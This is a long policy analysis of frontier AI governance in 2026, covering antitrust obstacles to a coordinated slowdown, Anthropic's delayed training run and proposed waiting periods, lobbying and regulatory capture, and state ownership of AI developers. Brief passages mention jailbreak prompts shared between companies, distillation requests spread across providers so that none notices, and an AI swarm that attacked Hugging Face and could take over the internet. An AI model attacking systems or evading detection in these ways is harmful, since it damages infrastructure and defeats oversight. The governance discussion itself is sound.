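Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

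In 2025 the members agreed to share information about their models' flaws and dangerous abilities, and about attempts to attack or misuse the models. If Google discovers a prompt that gets around Gemini's safeguards, for example, the same prompt may work on Claude, so a warning helps Anthropic and does Google little harm. Members do not share their model weights, training methods or release plans. The Forum does not change the result in the table, because it does not inspect its members or fine them.

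Even information sharing between companies has gaps. According to Just Security, companies have not responded jointly to distillation because they fear competition law. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. A Chinese developer could spread its requests across several American companies so that none of them saw anything unusual. The companies might spot the pattern if they compared records.

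### From the employees' letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September 1,386 people had signed it, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers described the problem in the table, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

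In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China.

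On 12 September, the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for some of their safety conversations. Two days after his essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

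On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want three times their losses in damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. But a court may find that supporting a slower pace in public isn't an agreement, especially if nobody set a date or a limit.

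### Why agreements on pace are legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

If Google warns Anthropic about a flaw, both remain free to compete on price, quality and release dates. An agreement between them to delay their next models looks more like a cartel cutting its output, because customers must wait longer for a better product and may pay the same price in the meantime.

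An agreement between rival companies to slow AI development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors cannot defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing the safety benefits of a slowdown against the harm to competition.

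Companies have two options that carry less antitrust risk than agreeing with rivals to slow down. A company can delay a model by itself, since the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade applies only when at least two parties are involved. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

### The legal protection companies want

In its June blueprint for federal AI law, OpenAI asked for legal certainty for developers that share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. It did not ask for permission for developers to agree on pace, which it thought democratic governments should decide. By the autumn, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration dismissed the request as an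 attempt to keep out competitors.

In July, four members of Congress from both parties introduced a narrower measure, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let companies share information and help one another against certain AI security risks, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. Google supports the bill, and a software trade association quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) says the bill covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill.

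A company might argue that a joint delay in training is a way to prevent loss of control. This would be hard to prove under a related House amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026), which would require a company claiming the exemption to show that it acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. A slowdown also saves money and protects whichever company is ahead, so a plaintiff could always point to a second motive.

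Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the competition agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a planned agreement. According to Just Security, this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. The delay may matter less for an agreement on pace, which companies could negotiate while they waited. But the agencies may be unsympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions.

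A 2015 law already protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, although political objections have held up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over an antitrust waiver.

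### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) took the option that needs no waiver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run, and he proposed a law to slow the whole industry.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, no company leads by enough to delay for long without risking its position.

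The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside scrutiny, let the government block training, and impose a waiting period. A company that trained a model much more capable than the last could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself.

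Someone would have to check that a company was observing the waiting period. If an engineer asked the new model to fix a tool shared by the safety and capabilities teams, an outsider would probably never find out. An evaluator with an employee's access could check the records, which makes the proposal for evaluators important. Anthropic has already begun working with some.

Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic for commercial reasons. When new recruits say they chose the company for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, slowing down alone would be the better choice only if it attracted staff and customers worth more than 2 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to set an example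 while staying in the lead also encourages others to race.

### How much time the delays would buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group simulates how AI improves as it takes over more of the research, and compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a delay. Because many inputs are uncertain, the group reports the median of a wide range of results.

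One estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run while other research continues, which makes up for most of the lost time.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

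| Wait before research use | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Both rest on the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

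In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. None of these measures would add nearly that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland sees value in practising the technique, but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make decisions about individual models.

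Even a delay that barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive can be worthwhile. For example, if Anthropic uses a six-week delay to make its weights much harder to steal, its next model will be safer.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators have inspected one another since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff from other operators, who watch the work, interview people and check equipment. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the operators' chief executives the grades at a private meeting.

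Safety improved a great deal, with emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was only partly responsible, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident.

INPO depended on three things outside its own inspections:

- **A shared reputation.** Operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. A careful company therefore had a strong interest in a careless one.
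- **A regulator.** The NRC could shut a plant down. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after finding that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's chairman and president soon left.
- **Insurers.** The operators' mutual insurance company required INPO membership and took the grades into account when setting premiums, so a bad grade cost money.

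AI companies partly share a reputation. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, and a worse accident could bring strict laws for everyone. But a company may also gain customers when a rival has an accident. In 1979, most nuclear operators were local monopolies whose customers could not switch, so they had less to gain from one another's failures and could share what they learned without helping a competitor.

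The other two conditions are mostly missing in the United States. No American agency has clear legal power to take a dangerous model out of use, though the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. Insurers are more inclined to exclude AI risks from their policies than to inspect AI companies.

Engineers from rival companies would make poor inspectors because they would see the training methods that companies most want to hide. Companies would more readily accept independent evaluators. If METR or a similar group worked inside every frontier company, it could grade them all by the same method and tell each chief executive how the others had done. Competition law should allow this as long as the evaluators did not share release plans or other commercial secrets. But a company that received the worst grade could end the arrangement unless a law required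 it to let the evaluators stay.

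## How companies influence the rules that apply to them

Frontier AI developers can try to change the laws that allow regulators to inspect them. They lobby officials, fund election campaigns, supply expertise that lawmakers lack, exchange staff with governments, and sometimes warn that strict rules will drive away their products or investment. Most of this is legal and some of it improves the rules, but a regulator cannot hold a company to account if the company has decided what the regulator may ask.

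### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US government from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in those months, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

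The newer companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at roughly $6.5 million and $5 million. These figures come from a *Financial Times* count summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

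The totals don't show what the companies asked for. American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed, but the company doesn't have to say whether it wanted them stronger or weaker. POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight.

### The 2026 midterms

AI developers and a few wealthy executives and investors gave over $180 million to campaign groups before the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Many of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The largest cloud computing companies spend that much every 80 minutes, but it was a record for the AI industry.

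Two opposing networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not use the money on elections.

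The table gives Sataua's figures for some of the main contests.

| Race | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | A Leading the Future group and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
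| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future defeated Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, but gained little. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent attacked her over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

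A campaign group can claim a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

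Campaign money can influence legislators without changing an election, because a legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may drop a bill before anyone spends the money. But that fear depends on the group's reputation for winning, which the November results damaged. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Expertise

Companies may gain more influence through ideas than through money. Lawmakers who know little about frontier AI turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise "are not disinterested". By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but not on the US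 government's role. A legislator choosing among these plans would have only options that developers already accept.

Anthropic also wrote a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. The text became public only when someone leaked it in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

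Drafting bills is a normal service for a lobbyist to offer, and a competent draft saves a small congressional office months of work. It also gives the lobbyist's company control over definitions, thresholds and exceptions, which few people read closely.

### Staff who change sides

Governments hire people from AI companies for their knowledge, as UK AISI has done. But these recruits may own shares in a developer or hope to return to a better-paid job in industry.

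Former officials also go to work for AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired the former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

None of these moves proves that anyone did a company a favour. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid decisions that would make enemies there, and nobody can see the decisions an official avoided.

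### The threat to leave

In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Meta did withhold a new model from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

A company rarely has to make such a threat aloud. *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* argues that policymakers are reluctant to set rules that might drive the leading AI companies away, and that recent AI summits have become places to announce investments. The article is an opinion piece by Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on its AI ethics standards, but Chatham House found the same reluctance among middle-sized powers.

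A developer's threat to leave a jurisdiction because of its rules is more credible for data centres than for sales. The developer can build its next data centre in another country with cheap electricity. But moving its headquarters out of California would not exempt it from rules that apply to models it offers there, and giving up European customers would cost it far more than complying with most safety rules.

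### What counts as capture

Ernesto Dal Bó, an economist quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, defines regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". By that definition, patients who persuade a regulator to ban a dangerous drug have captured the regulator. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture more narrowly, as directing regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. This is closer to what critics of AI companies mean, but it requires judging what the public interest is.

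An official who hears mainly from developers may come to see the subject as they do, so a regulator can be captured without corruption. Ball adds that other groups could capture an AI regulator, including lawyers and health-care businesses whose work AI threatens.

Influence alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. These findings would be better evidence:

- The rule moved towards what a company wanted, and independent experts think the change left the public worse off.
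- Drafts, dates or records of meetings show that the company's lobbying caused the change.
- The company's arguments relied on claims that outsiders could not check, or it asked for one thing in public and another in private.

Advice is easier to trust when other people can test the reasons for it and when following it would cost the adviser something.

Early research on capture in AI policy relied on interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The study shows how experts thought companies influenced policy at a time when most of the current laws did not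 exist, but it does not establish that companies captured any particular rule.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety techniques, including evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB 53 partly fits this, because it requires developers to publish the kind of framework that the leading companies had already invented. But it also lets the state penalise developers for breaking their frameworks, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want.

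### The window that shrank

President Trump was due to sign his order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. The version he signed in June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

Developers gained up to 60 days of sales, worth about $820 million to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model that would bring in a tenth of it. Banks and water companies chosen as trusted partners also gained, because they could start looking for flaws in their own systems sooner. Government testers lost time, and anyone who would have benefited from the discovery of a danger that takes more than a month to find lost that benefit.

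Sean Cooksey of BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, called the change only "a minor win" for the industry because the rest of the order was nearly the same. He wrote that Sacks perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Cooksey was previously counsel to Vice President JD Vance, so his own career is an example of expertise moving from government to lobbying.

The review window moved towards what the industry wanted, and press reports suggest that the industry's allies caused the change. It is less clear whether the public lost, since a long review also uses up time that defenders need. The available evidence doesn't include an estimate from the testers of how long they need. If they had asked for 60 days and the White House had overruled them, the case for regulatory capture would be much stronger.

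### The audit that two developers supported

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law that requires yearly audits of large developers, while technology trade groups opposed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice, apparently OpenAI, helped the bill.

The two companies accepted a duty they could have fought. The law gave auditors future customers and the public an outside check. Developers that share less with outsiders probably lost the most, because they will have to change their practices more. The law did not protect the two companies from competition by start-ups, which are exempt until they earn more than $500 million a year. A $625,000 audit would cost a developer just above that threshold about 0.1% of its revenue.

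OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained from supporting the audit in less obvious ways. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which matching state laws become a de facto national standard. A company that operates nationwide saves money if every state has the same rules. The audit is also fairly mild, and supporting it could reduce the pressure for something stricter.

Letters and amendments from the negotiations would help show whether the companies softened the bill before endorsing it. Their later conduct is also evidence. Anthropic, for example, has since proposed a tougher check than the one in Illinois.

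Anthropic's earlier record is more mixed than its critics or supporters suggest. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's opposition to California's SB 1047 with its support for the weaker SB 53. Anthropic did help to weaken SB 1047, but after legislators amended the bill in August 2024, the company gave it lukewarm support, writing to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

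### The dispute over Amodei's motives

Sacks called Amodei's November plan to slow frontier AI "regulatory capture". He argued that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but companies making many small, specialised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which treats a model as frontier above 10^25 operations. Leading models now use about a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

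Sacks has a good point about the threshold. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, then 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. But his point only supports changing the threshold, which Congress could do by raising it or adding a revenue test like those in the state laws. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) shows.

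With that change, the plan would mainly burden the companies that propose it. An audit costs a large developer little relative to its income, but a waiting period burdens a company more the better its model is, because the company must keep its best model out of its own research for 60 to 90 days. A blocked training run could also leave billions of dollars' worth of computers idle.

A company can lose money from a rule it proposes and still gain an advantage over close rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. If developers agree to slow down equally, the leader stays in front. But Chinese developers outside the agreement could catch up, which is partly why Amodei opposes a general pause.

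Safety advocates attacked Anthropic from the opposite direction, complaining that its leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This criticism is more troubling than Sacks's, because Amodei was publicly calling for tougher rules while his staff circulated a milder text. Cimino answered that the draft left out things Anthropic wanted, and that the company was still working out how to turn its newest ideas into law. That is plausible, since the essay on pacing was only about a month old, but a first draft often shapes the negotiation that follows.

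Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in the start-ups he wants to protect. According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would instead discipline AI companies through product liability. But liability works poorly when a disaster causes more damage than a company can pay for. Neither man's motives determine whether a waiting period would make frontier AI safer.

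So far companies have had more success softening rules than getting new ones adopted. Industry objections helped shorten the testing window, but VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. This fits the fear of weak regulation expressed by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, though a president who dislikes regulation would produce the same pattern.

### Remedies

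Better disclosure would make companies' influence easier to judge. The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules on disclosing who funds campaigns and on keeping outside spending independent of candidates. It ultimately wants to end unlimited election spending, which would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the Constitution to be amended.

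Legislators could manage their reliance on companies' expertise more easily by publishing any draft bill or amendment a company sends them. If they had published Anthropic's text, outsiders could have read it without a leak and compared it with what the company was asking for in public.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they use their contacts for a new employer. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, and the most senior for two, but they can take the new job at once and advise colleagues behind the scenes. Few specialists would join CAISI if a longer ban kept them from working for any AI company afterwards. A narrower rule could stop testers from evaluating a former employer's models for a year or two and require them to sell their shares in AI developers.

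Wei and colleagues recommend that governments also have experts who do not depend on the industry. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races would fund CAISI at its 2026 level for almost eight years. Public experts would need to know enough to tell a president how long a test takes, and to publish that estimate before the companies' allies propose a shorter time, but they would not have to write every rule.

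## State ownership and state-led development

Even a government with its own experts needs access to models to examine and use. It can reduce its dependence on companies by owning some of what frontier AI requires, from the computers to an entire developer. The table lists these options from least to most government control.

| Option | What the state owns | What it can decide | What it still needs from companies |
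| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public computing | Data centres, or a share of them | Who uses the machines and for what | Chips, and often the models |
| Minority shareholding | Shares in a developer | Whatever the shares' rights allow, which may be almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Joint public-private project | Part of a computing cluster and its models | When to train and who gets access | Chips, researchers and money |
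| Multinational project | A share of a common developer | Its part in joint decisions | Chips, and researchers hired from industry |
| Nationalisation | The developer | Anything the law allows | Chips, rented computers and staff who agree to stay |

### Public computing and publicly funded models

Europe has the most ambitious plan for public computing. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories" at a cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Public money will cover only part of this, so private investors will have a say in how the machines are used.

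Researchers have already trained some large language models on public computers. In 2022 an international group trained BLOOM on a French state supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM was slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years older, but generally less accurate in English.

In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that would cost roughly $9 million, less than a hundredth of the cost of a training run on the scale of today's leading models. In its developers' tests of general knowledge, Apertus roughly matched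 a model that Meta had released more than a year earlier.

Neither model was at the frontier, but Apertus came with its weights, code and training data recipe, so outsiders can study how it was made. The project also gave public employees experience training a large model, which can help a government judge companies' claims.

### Shares in AI companies

The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025 in exchange for grants. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

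Sam Altman privately suggested a government stake in AI companies well before the idea became popular in Washington, according to Fortune (2026). NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* quotes OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. In June, President Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". In July, Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described "very preliminary" talks about the government taking 5% of OpenAI.

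OpenAI wanted its rivals to give up a similar stake. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Officials also disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned sovereign wealth fund.

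The talks had not produced a stake by the autumn. The fund was still a proposal in late August, when *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) examined it, and *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described it as an idea in October.

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. A stake of that size in OpenAI or its competitors would give the government very little control, because OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, Alphabet's founders hold most of its votes, and Anthropic's planned share structure gives public shareholders almost no say.

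The special rights attached to a government's stake can matter more than its size. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block certain plant closures and transfers of jobs abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over releasing a model, which would do more for safety than owning 5% of the ordinary shares.

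A large financial stake could even make the government a worse regulator. If it held $50 billion of OpenAI's shares and blocking a dangerous model reduced their value by a tenth, the decision would cost the government $5 billion, 500 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly argues that a government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them expand.

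Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes putting any shares the state holds in a separate fund with limited or suspended voting rights, and giving the companies no protection from liability or competition law. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but a passive fund would leave the state as dependent on the companies as before. Under Kalash's other conditions, which would help more, a developer could promise in return for public support to keep essential government services running and deposit its safety documents with a third party, in case it failed.

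A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that an independent commission would manage the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders's office expects the fund holding the shares to be worth $7 trillion and to pay each American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

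A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But a half stake in the companies would be worth $7 trillion only if they were worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic might account for $2 trillion of that total, so most of the fund would have to come from companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which earn much of their money from other businesses. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. The fund might therefore have to sell shares to pay the public, which would reduce its voting power.

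### Belfield's allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a frontier AI project run by the US government with allied countries and companies. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments contribute. The project would grow in five phases:

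1. The governments agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster in the United States, train a frontier model and test it throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it with a bigger cluster every year or two.
4. Private and national projects join. Chip makers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project.
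5. The project lets rivals such as China verify some of what it is doing.

The American government would probably make the final decisions. Allies and companies could object or leave, and Belfield thinks this would restrain a president who wanted to do something reckless. The companies would supply the engineers and much of the money, and could still profit from the models. Phase four would formally let companies train their own models, but a developer that cannot buy the newest chips would soon fall behind.

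Based on Belfield's figures, a training run around 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations and the equivalent of 10 to 30 million H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 30 million chips would take a little over six months, which is feasible, but 10 million would take 19 months. Belfield's electricity estimate of 3 to 8 gigawatts is too low for H100s. At 700 watts per chip, the maximum Belfield assumes, they would draw 7 to 21 gigawatts before cooling. More efficient chips could bring power use down to Belfield's estimate.

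The expected cost of the cluster is $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024 Belfield thought that investing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company", which would give developers a reason to share the expense. Hyperscalers together now spend more than $500 billion a year, so the largest companies may see less need for a government partner than they did in 2024.

The F-35 programme is also a weaker precedent for the proposal than Belfield suggests. He puts its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that is roughly what the United States expected to pay to develop the aircraft and buy about 2,500 of them. Britain, the largest foreign contributor, put only about $2 billion into development. Allies also had limited influence. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system.

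Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and several depend on the allies having real influence. If Washington can ignore or expel them, the allied project is much closer to a national one.

### A developer without the United States

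*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a different partnership. Middle-sized powers would pool their resources, without the United States or China. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and share rights to the models. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, because a body that needed every government's consent might move too slowly.

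The blueprint projects these costs for the world's leading systems:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

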